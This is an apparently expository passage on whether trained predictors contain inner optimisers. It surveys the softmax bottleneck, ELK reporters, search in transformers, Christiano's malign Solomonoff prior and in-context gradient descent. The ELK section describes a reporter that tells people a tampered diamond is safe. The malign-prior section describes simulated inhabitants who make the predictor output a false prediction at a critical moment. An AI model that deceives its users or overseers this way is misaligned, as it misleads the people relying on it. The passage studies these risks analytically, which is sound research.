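where $D$ is the width of the residual vector. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build every row of the table, and it can't exceed $D$, however large the vocabulary. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which raises the limit to $D + 1$. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) draws the consequence that, if the true log-probabilities have a higher rank than this, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

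For example, suppose the width is 2 and the tokens "north", "south", "east" and "west" have weight vectors pointing in those directions. The residual vector (0, 3) gives "north" a score of 3, "south" −3 and the other two 0, so "north" gets a probability of 0.91. But no residual vector can make "north" and "south" both likely and the other two unlikely, because raising the score of "north" lowers the score of "south" by the same amount. Any other arrangement of four weight vectors in two dimensions also rules out some combination.

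The limit has little effect on the model's top prediction. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that a width of 2 is enough to represent the most likely token's correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. They also cite work that extends this to more complex distributions over the most likely tokens.

The softmax bottleneck gives us no reason to expect a search. It limits which distributions the model can express, and a model that searches faces the same limit as one that uses heuristics.

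### What the output layer does to the gradient

The training signal passes back through the same layer, which turns a gradient over 100,000 token scores into one over the 4,096 numbers of the residual vector. Only this lower-dimensional gradient reaches the layers below. In five families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, Godey and Artzi found that the part of the gradient lost in this step has a norm 95 to 99 per cent as large as that of the full gradient.

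The surviving and missing parts of the gradient are at right angles, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If the missing part is 95 per cent as long as the whole, the surviving part is 31 per cent as long, rather than 5 per cent. If the missing part is 99 per cent as long, the surviving part is 14 per cent as long. This agrees with the paper's measurements of cosine similarity between the surviving gradient and the original, which are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction.

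Godey and Artzi think that this loss makes training much slower. They trained eight models of about two billion weights with the same transformer layers, but restricted the rank of the output layer to values from 32 to 4,096. After 700 million tokens, the highest-rank model had reached the loss that the lowest-rank model had after 11 billion.

In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) objected that this restriction changes the model's predictions as well as its gradient. He left the output layer intact and reduced only the rank of the gradient it sends back. Halving the gradient's rank raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the output layer's rank. The 0.06 is imprecise, and it isn't clearly above zero without the run he used to choose the learning rate. Murugan also found that the part of the gradient that doesn't reach the layers below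 is still useful, because it trains the output layer's own weights. When he prevented this in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63.

The two sides also disagree about why models failed a very simple task. Godey and Artzi trained models on sequences that repeat a single token, and with a vocabulary of 131,072 the models failed to learn the pattern. Godey and Artzi blamed the gradient, and noted that each token appeared about 300 times. Murugan calculated that those appearances came from only about five separate sequences per token, which might explain the failure by itself.

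Murugan's objection to the design of the main experiment is good, but his larger model had only 2.26 million weights, so his results don't settle what happens in models almost 900 times that size. The question remains open in late 2026. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second path for predictions and gradients that is less restricted than the usual output layer. None of these experiments tested for inner search, so even if the output layer does slow training, they give no reason to think it holds back heuristics more than search.

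### Locating the facts and translating them

In the vault, the scene determines the correct footage. A camera turns a scene into pixels by the laws of optics, and a graphics program can do much the same with a fixed calculation, without comparing possible pictures. The loss only compares the predicted footage with the recorded footage, so it would be the same if nobody could understand either. Ruthenis, by contrast, describes the predictor as putting its results into a format that people can understand.

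Locating the facts may be simple too. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A program can go through the points until it finds the diamond and then check which of these places contains it. The program may examine many points, but it applies the same simple test to each and does no planning.

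Text is a harder case because a person chose the words. To predict the next sentence of a witness's statement, a model has to predict which facts the witness will mention and how they will phrase those facts. People sometimes search for the right words, so a model might need to search as well. But that need comes from having to model people, which Hubinger and colleagues had already listed among their conditions, and it would exist even if the model's output were very wide.

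This also makes the drift from translating to convincing less likely in pretraining. The witness's statement exists before the model predicts it, and no reader reacts to the prediction, so a more persuasive sentence lowers the loss only if the witness wrote it. The drift is easier to imagine in later training, when people's preferences between responses help determine the score.

Christiano and colleagues describe a related problem with the reporter, the part they would add to the predictor to answer questions. A reporter could translate what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It could also work out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and answer with that. On training examples simple enough for people to judge correctly, both kinds of reporter give the same answers, so they get the same loss. After tampering that no person could detect, the second kind would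 answer that the diamond was safe.

Such a reporter is about the closest thing in the vault example to a model that outputs what people will find convincing. But it only has to predict what a person would believe, and it could do that with heuristics, without searching for ways to persuade anyone.

### Replies about transformers

A commenter on Scherlis's post saw no reason why turning a transformer's residual stream into token scores should require anything like search. The output layer does this with a single linear calculation. As evidence that no complicated translation comes just before it, the commenter cited the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The highest-scoring tokens are often reasonable early guesses, which suggests that the middle layers already hold predictions in nearly the form the output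 layer uses.

Ruthenis answered that this doesn't remove the problem, because if every layer refines the prediction a little, every layer has to both carry the simulation forward and work out what its new state implies for the next token. The logit lens can't rule this out, because it shows what a layer predicts but not how it reached that prediction. It also misses any information that isn't expressed as token scores. But his answer implies many small translations spread through the network, and a small translation is less likely to need a powerful search than a single large one at the end.

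Another commenter thought that there was no room anywhere for translation that takes a lot of computation. In a transformer, a signal can pass through any layer or bypass it in the residual stream, so a model with 96 layers has at least $2^{96}$ routes from input to output. The commenter thought that the output depends mostly on short routes. On this view, the model matches the text against a vast store of shallow patterns, and each match adds its own prediction to the stream. A substantial translation stage would then need many copies in every layer. Most routes pass through about half the layers, so the number of routes doesn't show whether the commenter is right, and someone would have to measure which routes affect the output.

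Ruthenis agreed that this probably described the language models of the time, and thought their architecture made it impossible for them to run a general-purpose search at the translation step. But he concluded that such models would never reach general intelligence, and that any design that could reach it would also be able to search, which would bring the danger back. The commenter concluded instead that powerful thinking might not need that kind of search, since transformers had led the field for over five years despite many attempts to improve on them.

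It is too strong to call a short search impossible. A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for 32 candidates of 128 numbers each, and one layer could score them all in parallel. The fixed number of layers limits how many times the model can use one round's results to choose the next candidates. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead in transformers that play chess and in language models that write rhymes. Any such look-ahead is much narrower than a general-purpose search, and it concerns the content of the answer rather than its translation.

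The limit is looser when a model generates text and reads its own words. In the comments on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, one contributor estimated that each token passes on only about ten bits, and compared a model's written reasoning to a row of copies of one person, each of whom hears what the last one said, thinks for a moment and adds a single word. Others replied that the model's attention heads also read its internal activity at earlier positions. With 96 layers, 1,000 earlier tokens and vectors of the size above, that activity could hold up to 6.3 billion bits. The token is a bottleneck only when the model needs to feed a result from its last layers back into its first.

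Language models have become far more capable since that exchange, and many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Murugan, for example, credits an OpenAI model with helping to design his experiments and analyse the results. This progress weakens Ruthenis's forecast that a different design would have to replace transformers. But it is poor evidence about search within a single prediction, because a model can carry out a search in its written reasoning. Companies also train these models on much more than prediction.

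### From search to goals

Even if a predictor did search, it might have no goals of its own. One participant in the thread guessed, with more than 90 per cent confidence, that gradient descent tends towards some loosely defined form of inner optimisation. But they were 75 per cent confident that gradient descent doesn't tend towards goal-directed agents in GPT-like models without further training. They knew of no strong evidence either way.

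A contributor to another discussion would not call inference inside a model alone a "mesa-optimiser", even when it involves planning ahead. Such planning, like the chess predictor's search, could serve only the prediction. Ruthenis's argument does not establish what the search would aim at, so we would need a further reason to expect it to aim at something other than prediction.

Ruthenis thought the decisive remedy would be to train a world model directly instead of through its predictions, though he didn't know whether anyone could. Some proposed designs partly do this by training the world model separately from the part that answers questions.

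## The ideal predictor that weighs every program

Ruthenis compared his argument from simplicity to one about an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. This predictor, Solomonoff induction, is named after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the idea in 1964. It has unlimited time and memory but outputs only a probability for the next bit. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that its predictions might be dangerous to rely on, because some of the programs it considers could contain civilisations that choose the programs' output to influence us.

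### How Solomonoff induction works

The data are a string of zeros and ones, such as a recording from a camera. A universal Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer that can run any program, supplies the hypotheses. Every program whose output begins with the data counts as one possible account of where the data came from. A program that is $L$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin $L$ times. The total weight behind a string $x$ is

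$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U(p)$ is what the machine prints when it runs program $p$, and $|p|$ is the program's length. To predict the next bit, we compare $M(x0)$, the weight behind the data followed by a 0, with $M(x1)$.

Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs reproduce them. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next bit is 0, the longer program is ruled out.

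This method is extremely accurate in the long run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a guarantee for any sequence that a program can generate without randomness. However long the sequence is, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates it. Using a different universal machine changes that length by at most a constant, but the constant can be large, and nobody has found a principled way to choose the machine.

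Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. There is no general way to tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print another bit, so the exact weights are uncomputable. Theorists study Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

Only a program's output has to match the data. One program might calculate the weather from physics, while another simulates a civilisation that copies out our weather records. If both print the same string, only their lengths affect their weights. The number of bits the predictor outputs at a time makes no difference either, because a video frame gives the same string, and so the same weights, whether it arrives all at once or bit by bit. A narrow output matters here only because it leaves out the computation that produced it.

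### A civilisation inside a program

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an exposition of Christiano's argument, considers programs that predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and picks out the typing. The second may need fewer bits to set up, because a universe can have simpler initial conditions than a room full of objects. Its longer running time does not reduce its weight. But it also needs many bits to specify where in the universe to look.

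A third option is to simulate a different universe in which somebody simulates ours. Such a program can be short even though it is roundabout. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks has to be typed ten times. The shortest way to write a long program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text.

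Christiano's argument starts from the possibility that a short program can define a universe with simple laws, in which life evolves and some inhabitants learn to plan. They might discover how simple their laws are and realise that Solomonoff induction gives their universe a lot of weight. The program must read its output from somewhere in that universe, for example by recording the state of one location at regular intervals. The inhabitants could guess the location and use it to reproduce the data that somebody elsewhere is trying to predict.

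As long as the inhabitants' copy is accurate, the predictor can't rule out their program. When an important decision depends on the prediction, they could write something false instead, for example to get the predictor's users to build an AI that serves the inhabitants' interests. The inhabitants would then have an outside aim in the full sense, although the predictor only adds up weights.

Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and then deceives need not be longer than one which only predicts honestly, because the deception needn't be written into the program. The program contains only the laws, the starting state and the rule for reading the output, and the inhabitants work out the plan themselves.

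### Counting the bits

To dominate the prediction, the inhabited universe has to be a shorter explanation of the data than its rivals. Take an invented case in which a direct model needs 1,000 bits, covering both the laws of our world and the location of the camera. The other universe needs only 900 bits, but it takes another 150 to single out this data stream from everything else that the program might print. The total is 1,050 bits, so its weight relative to the direct model is

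$$\frac{2^{-1050}}{2^{-1000}} = 2^{-50}$$

or about one in 1.1 quadrillion. More data can't change this ratio until the two programs disagree, because both have reproduced everything so far.

If we keep the 900-bit universe and vary only the cost of singling out the stream, the result changes completely:

| Bits to single out the stream | Total bits | Weight relative to the direct model | Inhabitants' share of the prediction |
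|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,050 | $2^{-50}$ | less than one part in a quadrillion |
| 110 | 1,010 | 1/1,024 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 90 | 990 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 950 | $2^{50}$ | all but one part in a quadrillion |

A difference of 20 bits takes the inhabitants from almost no influence to almost complete control. Showing that a universe with life in it has a short description is therefore not enough to establish their influence. Xu estimates that a universe based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, might take only 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to describe: six bytes for the rules, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for reading the output. Nobody knows whether such a small pattern would lead to intelligent life, and the 128 bits don't specify which of countless data streams the inhabitants will copy.

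Christiano had reasons to think that singling out the stream would take few bits. A direct model also has to locate its data, perhaps in the magnetisation of a hard drive on a moving planet, and that drive wasn't designed to be easy for a Turing machine to read. The inhabitants can pick locations that are easy to read and use many at once. In the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Christiano suggested they might arrange star-sized clumps of matter or build a quadrillion cameras.

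They could also concentrate on the streams most worth influencing. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in a thousand within those. This would reduce the number of bits they need by 30 to 40. If the 150 bits above didn't already allow for this, the total would fall to between 110 and 120, and the direct model would still have at least 1,024 times as much weight.

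A civilisation might be able to influence the prediction even if it was unlikely to try. Christiano pointed out that a civilisation with only a 1 per cent chance of deciding to interfere would lose about seven bits. If its program had 1,000 times the weight of the direct model, halving that weight would reduce its share of the prediction only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

The guarantee of accuracy doesn't prevent a well-timed deception, because it limits the number of mistakes but not the damage each one does. Suppose the inhabited program outweighs the direct model by $2^{50}$ and then prints a false bit. The predictor gave the true bit a probability of about $2^{-50}$, so its loss on that bit is about 50 bits. Under the guarantee, its total loss can exceed the direct model's by up to 1,000 bits. One such mistake would barely change the average loss over a long recording.

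### Cohen's reply

Cohen, an AI researcher, doubted that the inhabitants could control the output. In the Turing machines he considered, the output tape is write-only, so the inhabitants cannot find out what is on it. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0. Christiano agreed that the inhabitants would have to guess, but replied that this halves the direct model's weight as well as theirs, so the ratio between the two is unchanged.

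Cohen's other objection is that a program could single out our stream without any inhabitants. To copy our data, the inhabitants have to choose it from some distribution over streams worth influencing. A program could sample from that distribution directly. It would need the same amount of information to pick out our stream, but it wouldn't need a civilisation to evolve, decide to interfere and guess correctly how to control the output. There would also be no reason to expect it to switch to false predictions later.

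In the invented case, suppose 100 of the 150 bits pick our stream from the inhabitants' distribution and the other 50 cover their decision and their guess. The direct sampler also needs the 100 bits to pick our stream. It outweighs the inhabited universe if it can describe the distribution in fewer than 950 bits, and it also outweighs the direct model if it can do so in fewer than 900.

Cohen gave rough estimates, leaving out the cost that both programs share:

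| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Planning beings emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy streams worth influencing | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Inhabited universe, total** | **96** | |
| **Direct sampler** | **30** | 18–100 |

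On these figures, the direct sampler has $2^{66}$ times the weight. But the low ends of the five ranges add up to 47 bits, well below the high end for the direct sampler. Cohen said the ranges were correlated, which makes it less likely that all five are low while the direct sampler's is high. Even so, the estimates are too uncertain to show which has more weight.

Christiano answered that Cohen had picked the wrong rival. The direct sampler has to search possible universes for predictions worth influencing. Another program could search them for beacons, patterns that planning beings have built to be found, and print the messages it reads there. Christiano thought it extremely likely that a beacon would be easier to specify than an important prediction. This program would also rely less on the inhabitants guessing the right location.

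Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits, and during the exchange he lowered his estimate for the guess from 40 to 25. But he tentatively thought the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He added that the beacon program would need rules for combining several beacons and turning their physical form into bits.

Cohen and Marcus Hutter restated the case against Christiano in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They call his view the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him all his experiences. They say Christiano was wrong to think that the difficulty of locating the data gives the inhabitants an opportunity, because the inhabitants face the same difficulty when they choose what to copy.

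This is convincing when we compare the inhabitants with the direct sampler, since both draw from the same distribution. It is less convincing against the direct model, which has to specify a camera in a physical world, while the inhabitants only have to pick from the streams that interest them. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano put the description length of that choice at the logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, or about 20 bits for a million predictions. Cohen's reply therefore depends on there being a short description of the distribution that doesn't rely on the inhabitants, and neither side has written such a program.

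Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the demon were the simpler explanation, we should believe in it ourselves. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a similar view that its author used to hold, that if an ideal predictor rightly suspects it is in a simulation, we should suspect the same, and nobody is attacking the predictor. The author has since moved somewhat towards Christiano's position. One reason to resist the inference is that the weights depend on the choice of machine, and we may have no reason to adopt the weights of a machine that happens to give the inhabitants' universe a short description.

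### Could the inhabitants know enough?

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The inhabitants live inside a computation, so they can't simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable predictor. They would have to study users of a computable approximation instead. But if that approximation runs their own universe among its hypotheses, simulating it means running a slower copy of themselves. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when the program reads its output, that moment may be far in their own past.

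One commenter replied that the inhabitants needn't simulate everything. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess how it will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. This answers the claim that influence requires a full simulation. It doesn't explain as well how the inhabitants could make the detailed forecasts they need, since they have to reproduce a distant world's data exactly and know which future prediction is worth corrupting.

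The argument also doesn't depend entirely on the predictor being uncomputable. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a reader described a version of the predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. It has a similar accuracy guarantee relative to any program within those limits. But the limit on running time excludes any universe whose inhabitants would need longer to evolve and study other universes.

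### From all programs to one network

Training a network also scores only its outputs, which is the feature that makes the argument possible. Networks may also be more closely connected to Solomonoff induction. Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025) sketches a theory in which weighting every possible setting of a recurrent network's parameters by how well it fits the data is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs of limited length, running time and memory. Gradient descent would then approximate that weighting with less computation. Later the same year, *From SLT to AIT* derived error bounds for Solomonoff induction with limited computation, as part of an attempt to explain how networks behave on data unlike their training data.

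However, Solomonoff induction includes every program from the start, so it doesn't have to find the one that contains the civilisation. Gradient descent would have to build that program in small steps, and a partly built universe with no life in it would not improve predictions of text.

Running time is an even greater obstacle. If each layer of GPT-3 advanced the Game of Life by one step, its 96 layers would compute only 96 steps before the model produced a prediction. That is far too few for intelligent life to evolve, let alone investigate other universes.

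A review in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defends a version of the argument that doesn't require the predictor to simulate a universe. The predictor does need to prefer simple explanations, state its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and reason well about what other universes might contain. Such a predictor might look for an explanation of why it receives these particular observations. The laws of physics don't provide one, but the hypothesis that somebody is simulating its point of view does. It might then predict whatever it expects the simulators to do next. The reviewer believes this threat extends to neural networks.

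Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any such argument. The reviewer replied that we find it implausible only because we don't yet know enough about which universes are possible. The argument faces a more immediate difficulty for a network trained on ordinary text, because the supposed simulators' existence makes no difference to the next word until they interfere. Until then, a network that modelled them perfectly would have no lower loss than one that didn't model them at all.

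## Transformers that fit a regression while predicting

The best-studied candidates for inner optimisers are transformers with one to seven layers, which are small enough for researchers to compare step by step with a known algorithm. Several papers claim that these models perform gradient descent on the examples in their prompts, adjusting an estimate held in their activations while their weights stay fixed.

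### One step of gradient descent in one attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The simplest model of the pairs multiplies each input by a weight $w$. Its squared-error loss on them is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w\cdot 1 - 2)^2 + (w\cdot 2 - 4)^2\right]$$

and the slope of this loss is $5w - 10$. If $w$ starts at 0, the slope is −10. A step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves $w$ to $0 - 0.1 \times (-10) = 1$, so the prediction for 3 is 3. The true rule is doubling, so this step goes only halfway. A step size of 0.2 takes $w$ straight to 2, which fits both pairs exactly and gives a prediction of 6.

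An attention head can produce the same numbers. It multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token to get a score, then multiplies each earlier token's value by its score and adds the results. Suppose the query is the new input, 3, the keys are the old inputs, 1 and 2, and the values are the old outputs, 2 and 4. The scores are 3 and 6, and the sum is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$. If the layer's weights multiply this by 0.1, the output is 3, as before, and if they multiply it by 0.2, the output is 6.

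The two calculations agree because they are the same sum in a different order:

$$\eta\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_{\text{new}} = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_{\text{new}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. On the left, gradient descent works out the new weight and then applies it to the new input. On the right, attention compares the new input with each example and adds up the results, so the new weight never appears as a separate number.

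This works for linear attention, a simplified form that uses the scores as they are. Standard attention first puts them through a softmax, which would turn 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The output would then be about 3.9, and no weighted average of 2 and 4 could reach 6.

### Evidence from trained weights

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues published this construction and tested whether training would produce it. In most of their experiments, a prompt held ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output number, followed by an eleventh input. Each prompt used a new random linear rule, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising one. They trained a single layer of linear attention to predict the last output, and compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one step of gradient descent.

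The trained and handmade layers made nearly identical predictions. Their weights also matched after rescaling, which was needed because doubling one set of weights and halving another doesn't change a layer's output. Averaging the trained weights with the handmade ones left the loss the same. On inputs from a wider range than in training, both layers' predictions got worse in the same way. Two different algorithms that agreed on the training prompts would probably have made different predictions on those inputs.

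Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, to correct for the loss being steeper in some directions than others. For a five-layer model, the researchers had to tune two numbers per layer to get this match.

These models had an easier task than a language model, because they were trained only on regression prompts and each token already contained both an input and its output. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed both advantages by training transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. Each vector $s_{t+1}$ was $W s_t$ plus noise. The matrix $W$ was different for every sequence, so the model had to infer it from the earlier vectors.

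They proposed that the model does this in two stages. An early layer copies the previous vector to the current position, so that each position holds an input, $s_{t-1}$, and the output that followed it, $s_t$. The later layers then take gradient steps to fit a matrix to these pairs and apply it to the latest vector to predict the next one.

A probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover the vector at position 49 almost perfectly, which supports the first stage. When each vector revealed only part of the underlying state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, probes could recover several earlier vectors. The evidence for the second stage is best in the simplest models. When given the pairs ready-made, a single layer of linear attention learned weights with the same pattern as the construction. In a six-layer version, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights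 of each head with an expression that has only 16 free numbers and lose almost no accuracy.

The evidence is less direct for standard transformers with softmax attention. Probes for the correct next vector became more accurate from layer to layer, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer model also fell almost exactly as the error of an improved gradient method did after seven steps. The match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned that method for accuracy, not to resemble the transformer. But other methods that approach the best-fitting matrix at a similar rate would produce similar curves.

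The copying stage also explains why these models did worse than they should have when the researchers gave them ordinary regression prompts, although they still improved with more examples. The models paired every token with the next one, so they also paired each output with the unrelated input after it. In the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, for example, this adds the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3) to the real pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The weight that best fits all four is 1.04 instead of 2. Language models sometimes get briefly worse over the first few examples in a prompt. The researchers found the same effect here and traced it to the false pairs.

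### When training provably finds gradient descent

A match between a few trained models and an algorithm leaves open when training will produce that algorithm. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved an answer for one small model. It has one layer of linear attention, and its tokens already contain the current and previous vectors, so it can skip the copying stage. It learns to predict sequences that follow

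$$x_{t+1} = W x_t$$

where $W$ is drawn afresh for each sequence. $W$ acts on each coordinate separately, multiplying it by a complex number of size 1. One can picture each coordinate as an arrow that turns by its own fixed angle at every step and never changes length.

The outcome depends on how the first vector, $x_1$, is chosen. The main condition is that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x_{1i}\,x_{1j}^{\,r_2}\,x_{1k}^{\,r_3}\,x_{1l}^{\,r_4}\right] = 0$$

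for any different coordinates $i, j, k, l$ and any whole-number powers, and likewise for products of fewer coordinates. In other words, if a product contains some coordinate only once, positive and negative cases must cancel on average. Certain averages of fourth and sixth powers must also be finite and the same for every coordinate. The condition holds if the coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite averages of this kind, such as a normal distribution.

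The proof also assumes that training starts from weights with a diagonal pattern, in which each coordinate influences only the prediction of that same coordinate. Under the condition on $x_1$, the gradient is zero for every weight that would mix coordinates, so training preserves the pattern. Only two numbers change, and Zheng and colleagues show that their product converges to a specific value. The trained layer estimates $W$ by taking one step of gradient descent from zero on the squared errors over the sequence so far. The step size is that product divided by the number of pairs.

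However, a single step may give poor predictions, because a trained layer has to use the same step size for every sequence. In the worked example, 0.2 was the perfect step size only because the squares of the inputs, 1 and 4, add up to 5. For the pairs (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the perfect step size would be 0.05, and 0.2 would give a weight of 8 instead of 2.

With long training sequences, the product settles at $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^6]$, where $x$ is one coordinate of the first vector. For a normal distribution with variance 1, this is 3/15, or one fifth. In a long test sequence, the layer then predicts each coordinate as $x^2/5$ times its true next value:

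| Starting size of the coordinate | Prediction as a share of the true value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2.24 | 100% |
| 3 | 180% |

Since $x^2$ averages 1, the average share is one fifth, and Zheng and colleagues prove that longer sequences don't help. The step size is small because large coordinates contribute most to the squared error, and a bigger step would overshoot on them. The layer predicts correctly only for unusual starting vectors. For example, it does so if one coordinate chosen at random is $c$ or $-c$ and the others are zero, because every sequence then needs the same step size.

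They also studied a case that breaks the condition, in which every sequence starts from a vector of ones. Every product then equals 1, so nothing can cancel. If the experimenter holds fixed the weights that mix coordinates, training still arrives at one step of gradient descent. They prove that if those weights are free to change, training does not arrive at plain gradient descent on the squared errors. In simulations, the layer learned weights that were strongest on the diagonal but also mixed the coordinates. They interpret this as preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales or mixes the components of the gradient before taking the step.

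The theorem therefore depends on the statistics of the data even for a model this simple. It probably depends less on the diagonal starting weights, since simulations with random starting weights gave the same kind of pattern and predictions of the same quality. The condition is unlikely to hold for text, because words that occur together are strongly dependent on each other.

In a master's thesis, *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) found another departure from plain gradient descent. He studied a two-layer linear transformer that uses the same weights in both layers and takes inputs of two numbers. The best possible weights only rescale the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

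### Do pretrained language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that a transformer's ability to run gradient descent when trained on regression problems doesn't show that a language model trained on natural text does so. They also found the handmade weights implausible at scale. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse.

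They then taught LLaMA-7B tasks such as sorting news articles by topic in two ways. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and left them out of the prompt. The two methods gave different next-token probabilities, and their ten most likely tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to approach the accuracy that prompting reached with a few.

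A gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, but Shen and colleagues also found that LLaMA-7B's answers changed considerably when they reordered the examples in the prompt. The answers changed more than those of models fine-tuned by methods that process examples one after another.

This is good evidence against the claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the two-stage account, in which the model fits something much smaller than itself. Order can matter in that account too, because reordering the examples changes the false pairs. If the prompt above becomes 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, the best fit to all the neighbouring pairs changes from 1.04 to 0.8. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only one set of weights, in a middle or a late layer, and this didn't match better. But they couldn't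 test every part of the network, and a regression that exists only in the activations need not correspond to any subset of the weights. It is still unknown whether large language models contain such a regression.

### Several mechanisms in one small model

Bayesian inference is the main alternative to gradient descent as an explanation of how models learn from a prompt. On this account, the model infers which of the tasks it has learned could have produced the prompt. In a related account, covered in the next section, the model tracks a belief state about the source of its data. These explanations can overlap, because the best-fitting matrix in the 2023 experiments is also the most probable one under suitable assumptions.

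Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found more than one mechanism in the same architecture. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten possible states. Each sequence was generated from one of $K$ tables giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. One good strategy is to memorise all the tables, identify which one produced the sequence and look up the probabilities for the next state. Another is to count transitions within the sequence. If the sequence is A, B, A, C, A, B, A, then B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the model would give B a probability of about two thirds of coming next.

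The strategy the model learned depended on $K$. With few tables, it memorised them and failed on sequences from new ones. Above a first threshold, it learned to count, which works for any table, but below a second, higher threshold it later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between the two circuits during training, and suggest that the second is the number of tables the model can reliably store and retrieve.

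They found the circuits by replacing the signal along each connection with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. The counting circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and identifies which states followed them. The memorising circuit first collects pairs of neighbouring states. Its second attention layer then combines information from the whole sequence into a summary of the table that generated it, and a later part of the network uses that summary to adjust the prediction.

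The counting circuit shows that a good fit proves little about optimisation. As with Hanada's coin, the observed frequencies give the lowest prediction loss on the transitions already seen. The model finds these frequencies by counting, without improving a guess step by step.

### Building the optimiser in

If a trained transformer predicts by approximately solving a regression, a layer that solves it exactly should do at least as well. The 2023 paper introduced such a layer, the mesa-layer, partly to test this idea. On the artificial sequences, a model with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer beat every other model in the study, including seven-layer transformers. This fits the theory, but an exact regression solver would do well on regression problems even if transformers worked some other way.

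In *MESANET*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) made the layer fast enough for language models with up to a billion weights. At each position, every head finds the linear map that best turns the keys so far into their values, with a penalty on large entries in the map. It can also give less weight to older tokens. Without the penalty, such a layer would go straight to a weight of 2 in the worked example. The layer uses a standard iterative solver that can stop when its answer is accurate enough. When the solver stopped this way, the billion-weight model needed about 9 steps on average to perform as well as it did with a fixed 30.

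After training on 50 billion tokens, the model predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size, doing better near the start of a passage and worse further in. It scored 10.1 per cent against the transformer's 7.0 on unscrambling words from examples, but 41.8 against 52.3 on questions that require finding a fact in the prompt. Standard attention can pick out a single earlier token almost exactly, whereas a regression has to compress all the earlier tokens into one map. The differences suggest that a transformer trained on text does a good deal besides regression.

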